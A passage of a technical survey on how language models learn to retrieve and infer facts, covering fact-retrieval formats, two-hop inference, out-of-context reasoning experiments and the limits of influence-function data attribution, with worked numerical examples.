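In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, training a model on questions about half of the invented people helped it answer questions about the rest. This was an early sign that some documents teach a model how to retrieve facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, published in October 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee isolated the effect by training models in two stages. They invented 2,000 countries with capitals and used half in each stage.

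In the first stage, one copy of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned 1,000 capitals from plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals from the same amount of text in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question followed by its answer. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the other 1,000 capitals, always as plain statements. The researchers then tested both copies on 300 of these new facts. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over eight runs. Neither copy had trained on any of the prompt forms in the table except the first.

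| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well. The first copy still scored 0% on the list prompt after four times as much second-stage training, so the difference came from first-stage text that named none of the countries or capitals in the test.

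First-stage training also helped when the text was about currencies or gave false capitals. Averaged over the second and third prompts in the table, accuracy was 98.5% after first-stage training on correct capitals in five forms, 94.4% after training on currencies, and 68.1% after training that paired each country with another country's capital. With statements only, it was 1.2%. The false capitals appeared in only one form, and the researchers did not match the amount of text, so the errors may explain little of the lower score.

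A few such documents can raise accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the five-form training and instead wrote some of the second-stage facts in the five forms. They tested only facts that had appeared as plain statements. Accuracy on the list prompt was 12% when 1% of the facts appeared in the five forms, 38% at 5% and 74% at 20%. When they instead reworded 5% of the facts as other plain statements, accuracy was 0.3%.

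Jang and colleagues tested whether the model had stored the capitals it failed to retrieve from a list prompt. Just before the answer, they replaced the model's internal state with one produced by "The capital of … is" for a different country. Accuracy rose from 0% to 95%. The model had stored the capitals, but the list prompt did not produce a state from which it could retrieve them.

The skill is fairly narrow, as the last two rows of the table show. Success depended mainly on the last few words of the prompt, but also on what the model had learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts after first-stage training on statements alone, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many similar lists.

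*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a similar result for a very simple model. To make stored facts retrievable, fine-tuning must cover enough of the ways the pretraining text expressed them, but it doesn't have to repeat every fact. If it covers too few of those ways, the model can fail to answer a question about a fact it has stored.

### Learning to draw implications

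A model may also need to use a fact after retrieving it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught models that an invented person, John Doe, lives in Tokyo, then asked what language people in his city speak. They divide the parts of the model that produce "Japanese" into three groups. Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo. Upstream components turn the prompt into a representation of John Doe that activates this link, and downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese. The upstream and downstream components are the extractive structures, which the model must have before it learns about John Doe.

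The researchers propose that a model acquires these structures when it trains on an implication of a fact it has already stored. If it has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and then trains on a sentence saying that she speaks Japanese, it can reduce its loss by using the stored fact. The order of the documents should therefore matter, because a model that trains on the sentence about her language first has no stored fact to use and can only memorise the sentence.

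To test this, they assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities and invented two relations. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on both kinds of statement about 80 people, then taught it only the "dax" statements for 20 new people and tested it on the "wug" statements. The model learned the statements about the first 80 people regardless of order. But it did much worse on the new people when all the "wug" statements in the first stage had come before the "dax" statements than when the "dax" statements came first or the two were mixed. Even with the "wug" statements first, it improved slightly on the new people, which suggests another mechanism that the researchers have not identified.

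A second test moved the skill from one model to another. Let *W*_F be the weights after training on the facts, and *W*_F,I the weights after further training on their implications. The difference between them should contain the new extractive structures. The researchers added it to a model trained on a different assignment of people to cities, with weights *W*_F′:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,I} - W_F)$$

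If the difference contains only memorised sentences, the grafted model should give each person's original animal. If it instead contains a way to get from a stored city to an animal, the model should give the animal of the person's new city. The table shows the average rank of each animal among the 20 candidates, where 0 is first place and random ranking would give 9.5. The control graft comes from a model trained on the implications without the facts.

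| Model | Animal of the new city | Original animal |
|---|---|---|
| New assignment, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| Graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The graft transferred mostly the skill and some memorised answers, while the control transferred only memorised answers. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed weaker forms of the same effects, and only with suitable training settings. In some settings, the order of facts and implications made little difference, and the graft also transferred the original animals.

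The "wug" statements teach a skill, but combined with the "dax" statements, they also reveal which animal belongs to each city, a fact that no sentence states. The experiment therefore does not fully separate learning a rule from learning the facts the rule needs. The experiment with request forms separates them better.

Feng and colleagues also taught OLMo-7B facts that it would need as a second step, such as the name of Tokyo's mayor, and then asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. The right name ranked 1.8 out of 20 on average, so a model can use a newly taught fact as a second step, although Zhang and colleagues' small models struggled to do so. How well a model can use a fact this way depends on where it stores the fact. When the researchers kept the last eight layers fixed while teaching the facts, the average rank worsened to 6.6, even though the model could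 still name each city's mayor perfectly.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a related limit using facts that models already knew. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, taught a model the animals for some places without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. A model that learns "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich. Across 70 such relations, models often failed to extend the pattern even when they could recall the original facts. Success depended much more on whether a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal representation of the place than on recall. The correlation between this readability and success was 0.87 to 0.92 within each of the eleven models. The same kind of examples can therefore teach a model a usable rule for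 one relation but only isolated answers for another.

These results are a problem for influence functions, which usually score documents using only the final weights and so don't account for training order. If Feng and colleagues are right, a sentence about someone's language may teach a reusable skill when it comes after the fact about her city, but almost nothing reusable when it comes before.

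### Procedures and answers in pretraining data

The experiments described so far used text that researchers wrote specifically for them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* looked for similar effects in ordinary pretraining data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones on arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The models wrote out their working for the mathematical questions.

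| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but they were in documents that ranked lower. The influential documents more often showed how to solve the problem. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents included one with the formula or code for calculating a slope.

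A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on slope questions with different numbers, as we would expect if the document teaches a procedure. The correlation was mostly absent for similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, though the layout of the worked steps seemed to explain some of the correlation between slope questions.

Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation either. This seems to conflict with the request-form experiment, in which the same documents helped with every new capital. One possible reason is that Ruis and colleagues ranked only pretraining documents, while the models may have learned to answer questions during their later training in following instructions. The questions also covered many different relations, and a skill that a model has already mastered produces little gradient to detect. The 5 million documents were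 only a small part of the pretraining data, so the rankings could have missed rare but important documents of either kind.

### Facts that appear on one task and not another

If a model stores each fact once and learns each kind of question separately, it should be able to use a new fact in every kind of question it can already answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this on 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 by asking about 230 facts in six ways, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

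Let *E*(*f*, *t*) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact *f* on task *t*. Let *E*(*f*, other) be the first at which it gives *f* on any other task, and *E*(*t*) the first at which it gives at least a quarter of all the facts on task *t*. A single store of facts predicts that

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\text{other}),\,E(t)\big)$$

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and task that the researchers could test, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. When the model had already produced a fact as an answer on one task, it got the fact right on other tasks by the expected checkpoint 40% to 90% of the time. When it had only recognised the fact, for example in a multiple-choice question, the range was 3% to 42%. Both ranges exclude cases where the second task was judging statements, for which the rates were higher.

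The failed prediction does not prove that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each task. A model that answers a quarter of the multiple-choice questions correctly may still be learning how to answer them, so it could lack that skill rather than access to the fact. Elhelo and colleagues also found small sets of components that seemed specific to one fact on one task. For countries' official languages, switching off such a set in OLMo 2 lowered accuracy on that fact and task by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on other facts or tasks by at most 8%. Because their search rewarded sets with this property, the result shows that models have task-specific parts but does not rule out shared ones.

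Either way, a trace of Solen's birthplace from a multiple-choice question may not apply to an open question about the same fact, because the model could need different documents for each.

### Whether these documents are sources of the fact

The argument for counting such documents as sources is that the answer depends on them. In the experiment with capitals, the model never answered the list prompt correctly without the extra forms in the first stage. As a group, those documents were necessary for the correct answer, as were the statements of the capitals. Deleting only one of them would probably change little, but so would deleting one of many paraphrases of a fact.

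The argument against counting these documents as sources of a fact is that they help equally with every fact of the same kind. A page of other people's birthplaces may help a model respond to "Birthplace of Mira Solen:", but it would help just as much if Solen had been born in Ostrel. The page affects whether the model can give the stored answer, while document B determines what that answer is.

We can test for this difference by changing what a document says, retraining the model, and checking whether its answer changes to match. If B said "Ostrel", the model should answer "Ostrel", but if the other page gave different towns for the people it lists, the answer about Solen should usually stay the same. The results with false capitals fit these predictions, as does the graft, in which the same change in weights produced different animals when people had different cities. The exception is an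 answer guessed from the surname, which would change if enough other Solens had different birthplaces.

A document can both state a fact and help a model retrieve other facts. For example, "Birthplace of Mira Solen: Tarvik" states where Solen was born and gives the model practice with the "Birthplace of" prompt, which may help it answer questions about other people.

It is therefore reasonable to call a document a source of the fact only if it supplies the content of the answer, and to report documents that teach the skill separately. But they may still deserve credit. Suppose the model needs document B and any one of 1,000 interchangeable pages that teach the prompt. With *n* such pages, the Shapley values are

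$$\phi_B=\frac{n}{n+1},\qquad \phi_{\text{page}}=\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

B gets 99.9% of the credit for the answer about Solen's birthplace, and each page gets about a millionth. But if the pages help the model retrieve a million different facts in this way, each page's credit adds up to about one full answer, as much as B gets for this one.

### Removing the shared effect from a trace

A trace for one fact can leave out much of what these documents share by comparing two answers. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, used such a comparison to find training examples that led a model to write a faulty summary instead of a corrected one. They point out that training can make one piece of text more probable in countless ways without making the alternative less so. For a right answer *q*⁺ and a wrong one *q*⁻, the difference in influence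 is, up to a constant factor,

$$I(z,q^+)-I(z,q^-)=\big(\nabla L(q^+)-\nabla L(q^-)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The subtraction cancels a general tendency to write a town after "Birthplace of", but it may not remove the effect of learning to retrieve facts through that prompt.

A simple model shows why. Let *a* be the score that any town gets after the prompt, *u* the strength with which the prompt retrieves stored facts, and *k* the strength of the stored fact about a person's birthplace. For Solen, the correct town, "Tarvik", scores *a* + *uk* and a wrong town scores *a*. Suppose *u* is 0.5 and *k* is 4 for both Solen and another person whose birthplace the language model knows equally well. One document raises *a* by 0.3, another raises *u* by 0.1, and document B raises *k* for Solen by 0.5.

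| What the document teaches | Effect on "Tarvik" | Minus effect on a wrong town | Minus effect on the other person's right town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town follows this prompt | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| How to retrieve a fact with this prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Solen was born in Tarvik | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

B ranks last when nothing is subtracted. Subtracting each document's effect on a wrong town removes the first document, but the second still ranks above B because better retrieval makes the right town more likely and not the wrong one. Subtracting each document's effect on the right answer for another person leaves only B.

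The capitals experiment suggests that the second kind of document matters. On the list prompt, the model trained only on statements rarely ranked the right capital first, even when choosing among 2,000 capitals, so not knowing that a capital should follow can't fully explain its errors. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the influence on a wrong object, which could be one reason their rankings still included sentences stating the same relation for other entities.

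The second comparison works fully only if the model recalls both facts about equally well, so averaging over several people would be safer. It also removes only effects that the questions share, and doesn't change how much the model depends on the documents. If the model were retrained without any text that teaches it how to answer the prompt, it could still fail to give Solen's birthplace, even though none of that text appears near the top of the trace.

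## Facts inferred from hints scattered over many documents

A model can learn a fact that no document states if many documents each make it a little more likely. An interview in which Mira Solen remembers an old ferry dock, a travel guide to Tarvik and a history of the town's schools might together suggest that she was born in Tarvik, though no reader could learn this from any one of them. Unlike a two-hop answer, which needs two particular facts, this kind of inference may draw on hundreds of documents without needing any particular one.

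### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard experiments. The researchers gave Paris, Tokyo and three other large cities code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short examples for each city. Each example gave the distance or direction between the code-named city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby name could reveal the answer. They also added errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so that the figures would not match any the model had memorised.

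When asked what City 50337 was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food in the city from five options, they gave the right one a probability of 57%, even though the wrong ones came from nearby countries. A model that favours famous cities might answer "Paris" to any such question, so the researchers used as a baseline how often the models gave the same answer for the other code names. The models clearly beat this baseline, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

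Four other tasks hid different kinds of information. The results are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What each training example showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Often identified the direction of the bias, but not whether a coin was biased at all |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | Could often write out the function, but not always |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Low accuracy, but above the baseline |
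| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | 80% probability on the right values |

The coins give the clearest evidence that models pool many examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% reliability, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Every model preferred the answer "80%", but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. Using this difference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the coins they were trained on.

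The failures are harder to explain. Models could write out the function *x* − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never *x* + 5. After training on flips of a coin with an 80% chance of heads, they predicted heads more than 90% of the time. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to other Turkish cities. The two cities are about 350 km apart, so hundreds of distances should easily distinguish them, but the model's bias toward the more famous city outweighed that evidence.

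Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline at naming the city, whereas reversed and two-hop questions became much easier when the prompt contained the facts. This difference suggests that the model works out the city during training rather than recalling the distances and combining them when asked.

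### What the training changes

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. When they trained a small set of added weights in every layer, the model learned the training examples but almost never made the inference. It often made the inference when they added weights to only one well-chosen layer. They think the single-layer setup made it harder for the model to overfit to the training examples.

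The added weights pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The researchers then trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, and added it to the state wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as the added weights. The researchers suggest that the model already represents Tokyo in a way that lets it draw on its knowledge of Japanese food and geography, and that training moves the code name towards that representation. However, the trained vectors had little in common with the difference between the states for the code name and the real city, and they varied between runs.

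If training on each distance adjusts the same few numbers, no part of the result can be attributed to a single document. The distance examples may also have similar gradients, which would help a tracing method find these examples as a cluster.

Models can infer a general setting as well as a name in this way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century names for birds led it to behave in general as if it lived in that century.

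### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

In the experiments so far, models inferred a hidden cause from observations in the training data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) instead put the possible causes in the training data and the observations in the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of these behaviours. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in one of the three styles, as if it had written the replies, and asked the model for its name.

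After seeing sample replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without any sample, so the sample explains only part of that figure. It did not recognise the other two chatbots, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's style than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three.

A second experiment gave weak support for Axolotl. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had learned the descriptions used such words for half of its replies after four rounds, while a model that hadn't learned them needed all seven. The model with the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often early in this training, but the effect later faded. Imran and colleagues propose using influence functions to find the documents that led to such answers.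 A successful trace should return the description of Pangolin, which states what Pangolin does but not which chatbot is talking.

### Which facts support further inferences

Someone who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes in French is probably a native French speaker, even if no document states it. Mehri and Schütze call this kind of inference statistical generalisation, because it follows a rule that is usually but not always true.

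In the experiments with arbitrary animals, models did better on relations whose original answers a linear classifier could easily read from the models' internal states. The researchers controlled for recall, subject frequency, and the numbers of answers and training subjects, in case these relations were simply better known or involved more famous subjects. The correlation between readability and success was still 0.70 to 0.82 in each model. Recall correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74 without controls, but this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability.

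The models' mistakes fit the same explanation. When a model gave Munich the animal for Asia, the classifier had often ranked Asia highly for Munich too. The wrong answer matched one of the classifier's top three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It matched one of the original model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

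The researchers did not vary how readable a relation was, so readability may not cause success. If it does, the pretraining documents that shaped the model's representation of places also contributed to its answer about Munich, and a trace that covers only the fine-tuning examples would miss those documents.

### A worked example

A distance of 5,000 km with an error of up to 250 km, including rounding, places a city in a ring that covers about 3% of the Earth's surface. A second ring usually crosses the first in two places, and a third usually leaves only one of them. An ideal reasoner could identify the area from a handful of distances, so deleting one of 500 would not change its answer.

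Hints in ordinary text are vaguer. Suppose Solen could have been born in any of 1,025 towns, all equally likely at first, and each hint is twice as likely to appear if she was born in Tarvik as if she was born in any other given town. After *n* independent hints, Bayes' rule gives Tarvik the probability

$$p_n=\frac{2^n}{2^n+1024}$$

The table shows this probability for a model that learns perfectly from the hints, and how much the model's loss on "Tarvik" rises when it trains without some of the hints.

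| Hints | Probability of Tarvik | Removing one hint | Sum of the single effects | Removing all hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.68 | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 0.41 | 4.05 | 6.24 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 0.030 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.02 | 6.93 |

With 20 hints, removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing them all takes the model back to one chance in 1,025. This resembles overdetermination, except that no single hint would have been enough on its own. Adding up the effects of removing each hint gives a good estimate of the effect of removing them all when the evidence is weak, but misses almost all of that effect when the evidence is strong.

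Any 11 of the 20 hints would raise the probability above 50%, and removing any 11 would lower it below 50%. There are 167,960 such sets of 11 hints, far too many for any one of them to count as the source. A two-hop answer, by contrast, disappears if every statement of either of the two facts it combines is removed.

### Flat rankings

In this example, an exact leave-one-out method would give all 20 hints the same tiny score, so estimation errors would decide their order.

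*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* found signs in real data that influence on an answer can be spread over many documents. To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each document's influence by the amount of information in the answer, measured as its negative log-probability. By this measure, single documents usually had much less influence on worked mathematical answers than on factual ones, and the total influence varied less. A random sample of the corpus may therefore fairly represent the documents that influence a mathematical answer, but it can easily miss the few that matter most for a fact. The study did not look at facts inferred from hints, so it is unknown whether influence on them is spread as evenly.

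A flat ranking can also come from dozens of paraphrases or from a guess based on a surname. Reading the documents helps distinguish these cases, since paraphrases state the birthplace, surname pages are about other people, and hints are about Solen or places she knew. Editing the hints to point to Ostrel and retraining would be a stronger test. Existing benchmarks offer little help. In CATT, for example, the documents that state a fact are its only source, as Yu and colleagues point out.

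Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples as a whole instead of adding up individual scores. The score is how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without the set. In the example with 20 hints, removing one hint raises uncertainty by about 0.01 units, and removing all of them raises it by 6.92. Testing every set is impossible, so their practical method builds a set one example at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. It uses a simplified statistical model of the network, in which uncertainty depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. A training example that gives a true distance could therefore get the same score as one that answers the same question with a false distance.

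### Removing indirect evidence as a group

Research on grammar offers a better way to check such a trace. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues looked for sentences that teach a model a grammatical rule without containing the construction being tested. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested 15 grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences, only one of which was correct. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by influence and selected the top 60,000 that did not contain the construction. They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting weights and data order.

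For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on their own phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on others by 0.3, so the effect was largely specific to that phenomenon. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 instead lowered accuracy less.

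Many of the sentences were recognisably related to the rule. One test used sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where a relative clause separates the subject from the pronoun. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the pronoun and its subject but no relative clause. For the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure this, the selected sentences met parts of the structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

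The drop tended to be larger for rules the models had barely learned. That fits the worked example, where losing a few hints matters little once the evidence is overwhelming. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores may miss redundant sentences and that their filters may have let some direct examples through.

In a similar test for Solen, researchers would first delete every statement of her birthplace and confirm that a retrained model still answers "Tarvik". They would then rank the remaining documents using some wordings of the question, remove the highest-ranked group, retrain, and test with other wordings. The control group should mention Solen and Tarvik as often as the removed group does. Researchers should also remove groups of increasing size because, based on the example with 20 hints, we would expect almost no change at first and then a steep fall.

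Facts may be harder to infer than grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Oba and colleagues put invented words into training text. Models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. A fact about one person may be more like one of these invented words than like a general rule, because few documents bear on it.

### A set of documents or a property of them

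Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should identify properties of the training data, not just rank examples. A ranking applies to the training run that produced it, while researchers can test a property on other corpora and models. For City 50337, the property is that the examples give distances or directions from that city. Researchers can search for more such examples, delete them all and check whether a retrained model still names Paris.

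A plausible property can still be wrong. Matlin and colleagues distinguish four tasks, each of which needs its own evidence: finding which data contributed, explaining why, predicting new results, and showing that a change to the data helps. They discuss work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a small model's toxic outputs. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%, because the document scores mixed toxic passages with shared common words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. Suppressing dense clusters of influential tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The same property has not been tested on a different corpus.

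For most inferred facts, no short description will cover every hint. An interview about a ferry dock and a history of Tarvik's schools have little in common except that both bear on where Solen grew up, and searching for documents with that property would require someone to recognise each hint. Developers who want to prevent a future model from inferring her birthplace still need a description that covers every hint, because deleting a list of known hints does not remove new ones. A list is more useful for checking why an existing model answered "Tarvik", provided that it gives the effect of removing the hints together.
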